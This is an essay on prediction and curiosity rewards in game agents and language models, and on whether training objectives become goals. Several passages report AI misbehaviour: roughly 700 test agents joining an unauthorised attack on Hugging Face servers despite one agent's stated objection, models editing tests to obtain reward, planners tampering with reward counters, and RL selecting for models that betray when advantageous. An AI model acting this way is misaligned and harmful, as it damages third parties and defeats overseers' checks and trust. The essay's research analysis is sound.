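Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-television problem, long a thought experiment, by putting a television in a virtual maze of nine rooms. They gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel, and one point for reaching the room farthest from its start. Without the television, agents that received only this point never found the room, while agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the room consistently if the run was long enough.

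Pathak's features filtered out the white noise, but they offer less protection against a television that the agent controls. A channel change helps the network identify the agent's last action, so training encourages the network to represent it. An agent that controls a source of noise can keep rewarding itself without making progress.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the network has to predict. A target network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce that list from the same screen:

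bonus = squared distance between the predictor's output and the target's output

The correct output now depends only on the current screen. If the screen shows a coin being tossed repeatedly, the agent can never predict the next toss, but the predictor soon learns the target's output for the pictures of heads and tails, and the bonus disappears. The bonus therefore measures how unfamiliar a screen is. White noise could still attract the agent for a while, since it never produces the same picture twice.

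The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure hunt through rooms full of traps. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward in this game only about once in half a million steps. Burda and colleagues compared three agents that all received the game's score, two of them with a bonus. These are their mean final scores:

| Game | Random network distillation | Bonus for errors about the next screen | No bonus | Average human |
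|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen did worse than the agent with no bonus, because it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game program sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. This unintentionally created a noisy-television problem, because the agent could not predict whether a step at the border between the rooms would take it across, and so kept earning the bonus there.

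Agents trained with random network distillation and no score found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They gained points by picking up keys and other objects, but stopped once these became familiar, so their scores did not stay high. Agents that also received the score often collected all the points they could reliably get and then began jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience.

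The bonus did little to improve long-range planning. The level has four keys and six doors. To finish it, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors, but it rarely did.

Later researchers have used and refined the method. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) trains the target network too, instead of leaving it random, and reports significantly higher scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Private Eye than the methods it was compared with. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) uses the original bonus as a standard component of its Montezuma's Revenge agent.

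### A reward for familiarity

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave their agents the opposite reward:

r(s) = ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the new state s under a simple model fitted to what the agent has seen so far in the current episode. The reward is the negative surprisal, so it is highest for familiar states. In an environment where nothing happens unless the agent acts, the agent could get a high reward by staying put, like the animal in the dark room. The researchers therefore chose environments that keep changing by themselves.

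They illustrate the idea with a robot that can stand in changeable weather or build a shelter. Suppose there are four kinds of weather, and the robot has spent ten hours outside. Its model estimates probabilities by counting, with each of the five states (four kinds of weather and the shelter) starting at one. The first hour in the shelter then has a probability of 1/15 and a reward of −2.7, while another hour outside would give a reward of about −1.5, so a robot that considered only the next hour would never go in. By the tenth hour in the shelter, its probability is 10/24 and the reward is −0.9. Over twenty hours, the shelter's total is −21.1, compared with about −28.6 outside if the four kinds of weather are equally common, and the difference grows with every further hour.

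In Tetris, blocks keep falling whatever the player does. The surprise-minimising agent learned to clear rows and eventually played without losing, matching an agent penalised directly for losing. In Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

Agents with a curiosity reward got worse at these games as they trained. In Tetris, they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. Robots with a curiosity reward fell in many different ways, jumping off the cliff and rolling around on a treadmill.

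Which reward leads to useful behaviour therefore depends on the environment. In most of the Atari games, unfamiliar screens appear only if the agent plays well, so Berseth and colleagues expect their method to do poorly there. The two rewards can also work together. In a maze with pursuing enemies, a safe room lay behind doors whose positions changed in every episode. Searching for the doors raises surprise at first and lowers it later. With only the reward for familiarity, the agent did not explore enough to find the room. It succeeded when the researchers added a bonus for rarely visited states.

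They also filled the model with pictures of a particular Tetris board, such as a box or a checkerboard, before play began. The agent then arranged the falling blocks to resemble that board. The pictures gave the agent a preference in the form of an expectation. This is a practical version of Friston's reply to the dark-room objection, in which an animal acts to fulfil its expectations. But the model also updates with experience, so a different board could gradually become just as familiar.

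### Rewarding a correct guess about text

Language models can also receive a reward for prediction, although the usual next-token loss already trains them to predict. The reward is meant to train the reasoning that comes before the prediction. Ordinary text contains the next token but seldom the reasoning that would help predict it.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their method Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model reads the beginning of a text, writes out some reasoning and then guesses how the text continues:

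r = 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends; otherwise r = 0

If the next token after "The pianist played the wrong" is "note", the model earns 1 for guessing "note" and 0 for guessing "chord". The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct guesses more likely. Unlike the log score, this reward favours always guessing the most likely token.

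Despite the method's name, Dong and colleagues started with a fully trained model with 14 billion weights, which had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's output. The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. They used a smaller model to select the tokens that were hard to predict. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with 256 positions per step and eight attempts at each position, for a total of about two million attempts, each with its own written reasoning.

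On the hardest tokens, the RPT model guessed correctly 23.8% of the time. The original model was right 20.4% of the time when it guessed directly but only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so the RPT model may have mostly learned how to reason about this unusual task at all. The training also helped with ordinary questions. After further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the original model 52.7%.

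Dong and colleagues also trained the original model on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss. Its score on the problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0%. A fall this large suggests that the extra training disrupted the model's tendency to reason before answering. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that RPT would be better than next-token prediction for training a model from scratch.

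### Rewarding useful thoughts

A reward of 0 or 1 ignores how much the reasoning helped. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, measure the help directly:

r = ln p(next token | text and thought) − ln p̄(next token | text)

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts the same token without a thought. If the copy gives "note" a probability of 0.25 and a thought raises this to 0.5, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If a thought leads the model toward "chord" and lowers the probability of "note" to 0.1, the reward is −0.92. On average, the reward equals the amount by which the thought lowers the cross-entropy loss. Training uses the reward only to make useful thoughts more likely and includes no ordinary next-token loss.

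The copy keeps 99.9% of its old weights at each step and takes the rest from the current model. If the copy never changed, the model would soon be compared with a much weaker predictor. If it followed the model without delay, the difference between the two terms would shrink toward zero, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues expect this would encourage degenerate strategies.

The first test of the method used a base model with 1.7 billion weights and a billion tokens of text, but rewarded only one randomly chosen prediction per document. The model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%. Next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After identical post-training, the model trained with the new method scored 42.5% and the next-token version scored 39.9%.

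Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so comparing the methods on equal amounts of text is not quite fair. In a separate experiment, the researchers equalized computation instead, giving the ordinary method 6 billion tokens and RLP 170 million. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4% against 38.0%.

A larger model, with 12 billion weights, improved from 42.8% to 61.3% after only 250 million tokens of RLP. After post-training, the model scored 68.1% with RLP and 65.3% without it, so the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Post-training could therefore also provide much of the early gain. The gains were uneven as well. Before post-training, the score on one mathematics competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2%.

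Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT on the 1.7-billion-weight model. With equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. RPT had previously improved a larger model that could already reason well, so RLP may not outperform RPT when training starts from such a model.

### Rewarding a sentence with the right meaning

A sensible guess can use different words from the text. Li and colleagues therefore ask the model to reason about the next segment, usually a sentence, and have another language model judge the result. In their method, RLPT, the reward is

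r = 1 if the judge finds that the guess has the same meaning as the start of the true continuation; otherwise r = 0

If the text continues "She stopped and apologised", the guess "She broke off and said sorry" can earn the full point. A judge that accepts paraphrases can also make mistakes, so the reward depends on the judge's accuracy as well as on the text. In a second version of the task, the model sees the text on both sides of a missing segment and fills it in. Training alternates between the two versions.

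Base models follow instructions too poorly to begin this task, so Li and colleagues first trained them on examples of instructions and answers, and used the resulting models as the baseline. For a model with 4 billion weights, RLPT raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 20.6% to 27.2%. The lead was smaller after further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, when the model trained with RLPT scored 29.9%, compared with 27.6% for a model that had skipped it.

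All three methods have results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The starting models differ too much to rank the methods by score, but the table shows how each method compares with its own baseline.

| | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes, in billions of weights | 14 | 1.7, 12 and 14 | 3, 4 and 8 |
| Attempts at each prediction | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Predictions or text used | 256 predictions per step, for 1,000 steps | 170 million to 1 billion tokens of text | 512 predictions per step |
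| Baseline | The original reasoning model | The base model after more next-token training | The base model after instruction training |
| MMLU-Pro, baseline and result | 68.9% and 71.1% (14 billion) | 27.8% and 34.6% (1.7 billion) | 59.7% and 64.8% (4 billion) |

The RLPT baseline received less total training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of additional training. RLP's comparisons come closest to separating them, because one matches the amount of text and another matches the amount of computation.

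### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Since 2025, some researchers have also added curiosity bonuses to the reinforcement learning that language models go through in post-training. Rewarding only correct answers tends to make one successful way of answering more and more likely, until the model hardly tries any others. A bonus for unusual answers can counteract this. One simple form uses the average surprisal per token that the model assigns to its own answer:

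reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + b × average surprisal

If b is 0.1, a routine correct proof with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats receives a reward of 1.03, and an unusual correct proof with 1.2 nats receives 1.12. But a string of random words with an average surprisal of 8 nats would receive 0.8, nearly as much as a proof, without answering the question. A model that produced such strings for the reward would have the noisy-television problem, with noise it generated itself. Engineers can prevent this by capping the bonus or giving it only for correct answers.

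This bonus encourages variety in what the model writes, so the surprise is about the model's own output rather than the world. It would be closer to the game-playing agents' curiosity if the model could also search the web or run experiments, and the bonus depended on how badly the model predicted the results.

### Choosing a text and thinking about one

RPT, RLP and RLPT give a model no practice in seeking out something to learn, because the training program chooses the text and the model can raise its reward only by reasoning better about it. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, can raise its reward by walking into another room.

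To compare what each reward favours, suppose the model can choose which of three texts to read. The first repeats a single line, which the model predicts perfectly. The second records the tosses of a fair coin. The third is a worked mathematics problem, where the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 without reasoning and 0.9 with it.

| Text | Reward for surprise, without reasoning | RPT's reward for a match, on average | RLP's reward for a useful thought |
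|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mathematics problem | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The reward for surprise is highest for the coin tosses, which are unpredictable like the noisy television. RPT's reward is highest for the repeated line, which is as predictable as a dark room. RLP's reward is highest for the mathematics, because thinking cannot improve a prediction that is already perfect or one that depends on chance. RLP resembles a reward for learning progress in this respect, but it compares predictions with and without a thought instead of predictions at different times.

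In the experiments, the engineers chose the text. Dong and colleagues filtered out the easy tokens, so their model couldn't earn reward from repeated lines. Reinforcement learning might produce the preferences in the table if choosing text were part of the task, but these results don't show that the trained models have them.

### After the reward stops

Neither family of experiments has shown that a reward based on prediction leaves a lasting preference. The nearest evidence comes from Pathak's Mario agent. The researchers trained it with the curiosity reward on the first level, then fixed its weights and ran it on the third, so the reward could no longer affect it. It covered an average distance of 319, compared with 12 for an agent trained from scratch on the third level. On the second level, which looks quite different because it is set at night, it covered only 32. A habit of running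 right and jumping over things could explain the third-level result just as well as a desire to see something new.

When the researchers instead continued training on the third level with the curiosity reward, the distance fell from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past a certain point, and everything before it was familiar, so further updates provided almost no reward. These updates slowly degraded its policy. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, but it is simpler to say that the agent forgot how to play. A stable preference for novelty should have survived a period with nothing new to find.

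The design of these agents gives another reason for doubt. The policy network receives the screen but not the prediction error, so it would press the same buttons if engineers deleted the forward model after training. Whatever the agent still seeks must come from what its policy has learned about screens.

The surprise-minimising agent is a better candidate, because its policy also receives a summary of what has been familiar in the current episode. In the maze, it found the doors even though they moved between episodes, which shows that it could change its route to reach the same goal. That goal might have been low surprise or the safe room itself. Researchers could test which it was by making the safe room chaotic and a corridor calm. An agent whose goal is low surprise should then stay in the corridor.

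A test for curiosity could adapt the listener's two buttons. The experimenters would fix the agent's weights and offer it one door to familiar rooms and one to new rooms, with no points behind either. They would let the agent see whenever they swapped the doors. An agent with a learning drive should keep choosing unfamiliar rooms, even when that means giving up a few points. Agents trained only on the game's score would serve as controls, since they might also explore. To see how durable the preference was, the experimenters could resume training the agent on an unrelated task and test it again.

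The language-model results show lasting skill, since RLP's advantage survived post-training, but they don't establish a preference. A student paid to take a mathematics course may also reason better afterwards without wanting to solve another problem. To test for a preference, researchers could fix the models' weights, describe the three texts in the table and let each model choose which to read, without telling it to learn or to predict well. They would change the labels and the order between trials and sometimes attach a small penalty to the favourite. They would also test a copy of each model that had been trained on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss. If the RPT model kept choosing the repeated line and the RLP model kept choosing the mathematics, while their copies did neither, the rewards would be the likely cause.

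## Philosophical argument: does a training objective become a goal?

### Patel and Sutton on goals

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel claimed that language models have a goal, next-token prediction. Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He explained that the tokens arrive and predicting them does not influence them. Patel accepted that next-token prediction was not a goal about the external world.

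Patel and Sutton were using the word "goal" in different senses. Patel meant the result a system is trained toward. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so for him a goal has to be something a system can bring about. Next-token prediction is a goal in Patel's sense but not in Sutton's.

Sutton also denied that a model makes real predictions about its own conversations. He argued that the model is not surprised when a user says something unexpected, because it doesn't change as a result. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes notice that its approach is wrong and start again. Both are right about what happens, since a conversation changes the model's context but not its weights. They disagree about whether a change that ends with the conversation should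 count as surprise.

Patel also described next-token prediction as "very short-horizon RL" when he and Sutton were discussing children. He compared a child who tries to say a word and gets it wrong to a network that guesses a token and then sees the true one. He is right up to a point, since a one-token episode with a suitable reward gives the same update. Sutton objected that the training data include the correct action, which ordinary life almost never provides. A child who says "nana" may hear her father say "banana", but nobody shows her which muscles to move.

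Sutton had fewer doubts about mathematics, where he agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He said an agent's reward could be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He would add an intrinsic reward for increasing the agent's understanding of its environment. His agent also has a model of the world, which learns independently of reward by comparing its predictions with what happens. If that learning were enough to make the agent seek understanding, the intrinsic reward would be unnecessary.

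### Alexander's levels

Critics often call language models "just" next-token predictors. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander responds by distinguishing between different levels of description for a person or a model.

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
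| Main learning algorithm | Predicting the next sense-datum | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world, and methods such as arithmetic | Probably much the same |
| How the network represents it | Doughnut-shaped patterns of cell activity that track location, for example | Spiral curves that track the length of a line, for example |

The objective that shaped a system need not appear in the system's thoughts. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. She doesn't feel that she is predicting anything either, although Alexander thinks she learned addition partly by predicting what her teacher would say after "three plus three is". Similarly, a model trained on next-token prediction need not do a sum by recalling which tokens tend to appear together.

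His best example is a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. A separate feature for every count would take up about 100 dimensions, while a single feature that rises with the count would be too imprecise. Claude instead uses spiral curves in six dimensions and compares two numbers by rotating them. Claude learned this method through training for prediction, but the method itself is a way of counting.

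This is a good answer to the word "just", because it shows that we can infer little about what a network can compute from its training objective. It doesn't show that predictors have drives. Alexander also describes meeting a tiger, where a predictive brain learns to expect the pounce, the roar and the burst of pain. This explains why a person expects pain, but not why she runs away, since she could predict the bite equally well if she stood still. She runs because pain is bad for her, and the table has no row for what is good or bad for a learner. People evolved hunger, pain and other rewards, but a base model has had no rewards of this kind.

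Alexander admits that his comparison with reproduction is slightly off, because reproduction belongs to the outer level and token prediction to the inner one. The writer Robert Wright thinks that training a language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning, and he discusses this view with Yascha Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*. On that view, training might build drives into a network as evolution built hunger into animals, without making the network want a low loss. But hunger spread because it led animals to find food. A network in pre-training doesn't act, so a hunger of its own would not help it predict text. It would lower its loss by representing the hunger of the people in its texts, since a starving character in a novel is quite likely to ask for bread.

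### Turner on reward

Even a system that acts and receives rewards may not have reward as its goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in July 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward over completing the task when it could have only one. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it would give up the pizza to get the reward.

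Policy-gradient training doesn't automatically produce such an agent, because the reward only scales the update to the weights. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it at all. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. If that computation was "the pizza is on the left, so go left", the agent becomes more likely to go toward pizza. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't imply that the agent must want it.

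In 2023 Turner added a note that *Reward is not the optimization target* is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of what its actions will lead to. The essay therefore does not apply to agents that plan, and people also plan. Suppose an agent predicts the reward from each of several plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. If it predicts 3 for eating the pizza and 10 for tampering with the reward counter, it will tamper with the counter. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

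However, a planner pursues the reward it predicts, which may differ from the reward the program would give. If every reward it has seen came with pizza, it may predict reward from the pizza and not from the counter. Whether it tampers depends on what it has learned about how the reward works, so planning makes reward-seeking more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Language models have also found ways to get rewards that their developers did not intend. A model that edits a test instead of repairing the program seems to fit Turner's definition, because it chooses reward without the task, but its goal may only be to make the tests pass. To tell which, engineers could tell the model that passing the tests will earn no reward this time. The model should then stop editing the tests if its goal was reward, but continue if its goal was to make them pass. The engineers would also have to check that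 the model believed them.

Turner's argument is stronger for a prediction loss than for a reinforcement learning reward. A reinforcement learner may find by chance a way to get reward without doing the task, and training then makes that behaviour more likely. In next-token training, the network's guesses cannot change the text or the program that computes the loss, so updates cannot reinforce tampering. A network could still generalise unexpectedly and seek low loss once it could act, but its training gives no particular reason to expect this.

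### Imitation with and without wanting

Steven Byrnes thinks Alexander's comparison fails at the step from prediction to behaviour. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes pre-training as a process that "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When the network observes that the next letter is "a", training makes it more likely to output "a" in that context. A person watching someone else also predicts sights and sounds, but to act she has to send commands to her own muscles. Someone who has heard a sonata a hundred times may predict every note and still be unable to play it. A language model that can predict every word of a text can also write it, because its predictions and its outputs have the same form.

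Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. For example, they are more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does. A base model does not need such a motive, and will continue a speech by a hated politician as readily as one by a beloved politician.

Young songbirds show how imitation can depend on a motive. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, explains in the magazine Asterisk that young birds memorise an older bird's song and then practise thousands of times. Dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the remembered song. The difference between the two sounds serves as a reward for singing, whereas training a language model would use a similar difference as a loss. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals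 and it performs the song as learned.

Patel raised a possible objection with Sutton, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, make the bait and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to prediction and trial-and-error learning. Henrich's example shows that people need to imitate, which Byrnes does not deny, but not that they imitate without wanting to.

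Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal in mice that strengthened any action the animal repeated, whatever its value. This is a better challenge to Byrnes's claim, because it shows that a brain can turn an action into a habit without rewarding it. But the signal strengthened the mouse's own actions, so it is still not a mechanism for copying someone else. Byrnes's claim is also hard to refute as long as the motive may be unconscious. It would be easier to test if he specified which reward signals an experimenter could block to stop an animal from imitating.

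### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Byrnes estimates that 99% of a current language model's competent behaviour comes from imitating people and 1% from post-training. He illustrates this with partly invented numbers for the probability that a model correctly writes a difficult mathematical proof. The last column gives each stage's contribution in bits, where one bit doubles the probability.

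| After this stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pre-training | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks | 30% | 5 |

By this measure, pre-training supplies about 95% of the improvement. But a user who wants a proof would mainly notice the last stage, which raises the success rate from 1 in 100 to 3 in 10. So the percentage depends heavily on how one measures a contribution, and it is weak evidence about motives. The last stage's five bits could be enough to change which of two goals a model pursues, since choosing between two options takes only one bit.

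Byrnes also thinks that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" in pre-training, because they underlie the behaviour that the network learns to imitate. This is the most plausible way for prediction to give a model something like goals. To predict the moves in a chess record, a network has to represent that the players want to win, and moves sampled from its predictions will tend to be ones that a player trying to win would make. If the text describes a father letting his daughter win, and the network predicts well, the moves sampled for him will tend to be ones that help her win. These goals are those of the people in the text, and none of them is a goal of predicting well.

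However, Byrnes expects reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks to make models less trustworthy, because it rewards answers that a program can check and so selects for success by any means. Suppose that, of 100 kinds of behaviour in a base model, 60 are nice and stay nice, 2 are nice only until betrayal is advantageous, and 38 are rude or incoherent. Feedback that rewards niceness removes most of the 38 but rewards the 60 and the 2 alike, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1. Rewarding only success could then favour the 2 over the 60.

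He calls this picture oversimplified, and bases it partly on users' reports that models with this training lie and cheat more than earlier ones. His guess about the direction of the effect is reasonable, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect is. He also says his 99% estimate may stop being true as this kind of training grows. DeepSeek-V4's developers, for example, put each of its specialist models through reinforcement learning, so the share may well be lower now than when he wrote.

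### A small teacher inside the brain

If people's wants do not come from prediction, they must come from somewhere else. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Like an untrained network, it produces useless outputs at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch, and genes largely determine what it does. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

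Byrnes calls the components of this reward function innate drives, and *Social drives 1* says there are dozens of them. Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning algorithms, but squirrels may get a reward for burying nuts and people for gaining status. A wish to get out of debt develops from innate drives and learned ideas. It is not itself an innate drive, because the brainstem has no concept of debt.

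*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the division with a man, Ahmed, queueing for ice cream. A person with no social drives who sees him learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but she will join the queue only if she already likes ice cream. Most people are also somewhat inclined to fit in with others or feel sorry for them, which Byrnes attributes to further innate drives. On his account, watching Ahmed improves an observer's predictions whether or not she has social drives, but what she wants depends on her drives.

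The account has to explain how the brainstem, which has no concept of a colleague, can make someone feel ashamed in front of one. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives signals from many neurons and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as laughing, crying or getting goosebumps. It keeps the inputs that improve its prediction and weakens the others. A baby laughs when someone tickles it, perhaps because tickling combines a hint of danger with general safety. Over time, the circuit that predicts laughter may come to respond to teasing and then to jokes. Prediction errors thus help attach a motive to a new idea, but the motive comes from the reaction the circuit predicts.

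Some evidence supports this division. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This makes sense if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits, while the cortex repeats a more general design. But a region could have many cell types for other reasons, such as controlling breathing and body temperature. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of its learning centre. Marblestone himself says the details of the theory are far from validated.

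Byrnes thinks that an artificial general intelligence of this kind would also need an innate curiosity drive, at least early in training. Later it could seek information because it had learned that information is useful, for example in inventing a better solar cell. Information-seeking could therefore come from either a learning drive or an ordinary goal. A language model that searches the web while repairing a program may do so only to complete the repair.

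### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people acquire values. A shard is a learned pattern of decision-making that becomes active in certain situations and pushes toward a certain kind of outcome. A baby who tastes juice gets an innate reward, which strengthens whatever led to the drink, perhaps reaching for a carton in front of her. She also learns through prediction that the carton still exists when it is behind her. Later rewards can strengthen turning round to look for it, and the reflex gradually becomes something more like a value.

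Predictive learning has a larger role here than in a simple picture of innate wants, because it determines what a learner can value. Two children with identical innate rewards could want different things if they had learned to categorize the world differently. Sensory preconditioning experiments support part of this idea, since what the rats learned without a reward later changed what they did to get one.

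Neither the rat experiments nor shard theory shows that predictive learning can produce a value by itself. The rats still needed the food, and in shard theory reward starts the process. Byrnes also thinks explicit goals come from innate drives and learned content together, so his account is closer to shard theory than it may look. Shard theory emphasises what a person learned in her particular circumstances, while Byrnes emphasises the many specialised rewards that direct the learning.

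If shard theory is right, post-training rewards could strengthen concepts that a language model had already learned from text. A reward for polite answers might strengthen politeness, a wish to please or the imitation of a butler. Which of these it strengthened would depend on the computation that produced the answers, not on the choice of the reward's designer.

### Knowing and caring

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 5 October 2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador distinguishes knowing from caring. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents this fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. His example is an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure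 harm," but went back to work after another urged it to continue. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care.

These definitions suit the question because prediction can easily produce knowledge in his sense. A network predicting court transcripts has to represent which actions people consider harmful, since this affects what the lawyers will say. But his definition of caring is too loose. The agent's objection did interrupt it for a while, so the fact changed its behaviour a little. Harm also affects the behaviour of a saboteur who chooses the target where an attack would hurt the most people. A useful definition would have to include the direction of the effect and how well it persists under pressure.

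A base model shows why durability matters. If it is continuing a story about a conscientious engineer, its representation of harm will make it less likely to write that she cuts the power to a hospital. In a story about a terrorist, the same representation may make it more likely to write that the attack happens. The representation affects the output in both stories, so the model cares in Zador's sense, but the effects go in opposite directions. A preference about outcomes would have to favor the same outcome whichever story the model was continuing.

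Zador looks to biology for goals that last, arguing that animals have a small set of wants that keep control over a much larger cognitive system. This is close to Byrnes's division of the brain. By contrast, The Transmitter describes the final round of training in language models, which rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, as a veneer that people can easily strip away.

Hunger involves much more than an error signal. Byrnes says that when an animal lacks food, its steering subsystem makes it feel hungry, starts to reward the cortex for getting food, slows growth and reduces sensitivity to pain. *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback* accepts that this is feedback control in a broad sense but finds no clear set point from which an error is measured. It also argues that emotions do not correspond to error signals. Finding an error signal is little evidence of a want, or the reverse,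 if an animal can want something without a clear error signal and a network can have an error signal without acting on it.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, explains the Hugging Face incident differently. He thinks the part of a model that talks to users may seem to want to obey them without controlling the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who worked for good relations and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. In Zador's account, the model has the knowledge but doesn't act on it, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the knowledge may affect one part of the model without reaching the part that acts. Researchers could look for a representation of harm while a model writes the code for an attack, and finding one would favour Zador's account.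 Yudkowsky's view is a hypothesis based on his own use of two models.

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) sets a higher standard for caring, arguing that mainstream AI systems cannot truly care because they are not alive. By that standard, a model could protect people in every test and still not care about them. Zador's definition would count that model as caring, because he leaves the broader philosophical question aside.

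### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

A dispute is about words if both sides expect the same behaviour in every experiment. Patel and Sutton's disagreement over whether next-token prediction is a goal is about words in this sense. So is the dispute between Zador and *On the possibility of deep alignment*, unless the paper's argument about life implies that a living system would behave differently, for instance by continuing to protect people under pressures that change a model's behaviour.

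The dispute about Turner's essay is partly about words. The target of a reinforcement learning algorithm is high reward almost by definition, and Turner can accept this. His claim is about what the trained policy pursues. That is a factual question, and the answer may differ for a simple policy, an agent that plans, and a language model that has been given information about its own training.

Byrnes and Alexander agree that brains learn by prediction, and probably also that a predictive network can have a rich model of the world. They disagree about how far the comparison between brains and predictive networks extends. Byrnes claims that people need a reward to imitate others and that their motives trace back to innate drives. Both claims are empirical, and experimenters could test the second by changing an animal's innate reward after it has formed a habit or a goal. If the goal fades, it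 still depended on the reward. If the goal lasts and the animal finds new ways to reach it, the animal has learned to value the goal without the original reward, as shard theory would allow.

Developers could also test the effect of more reinforcement learning, which matters to them in practice. They could take one base model, give copies of it different amounts of training on verifiable tasks, and put each copy in situations where cheating would work. If the copies with more training cheated more, even when the instructions clearly forbade it, this would support Byrnes's concern. In that case, the model would have gained most of its abilities from next-token prediction, but a much smaller amount of later training would have determined what it used them for.

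## Preference tests: what trained language models choose

Language models give fairly consistent answers when researchers ask which of two outcomes they prefer. A model could have picked up these preferences from human text, from post-training or from the predictive objective. To tell which, researchers would have to compare base models with their post-trained versions, and few have done so.

### From choices to a ranking

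The most common test is a forced choice. The model reads two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a horse", and has to answer "A" or "B". Researchers ask each question several times because the software picks tokens partly at random. They also swap the order of the options because some models tend to answer "A" whatever it stands for. Such a model picks whichever outcome comes first, so its average over both orders is 50% for each.

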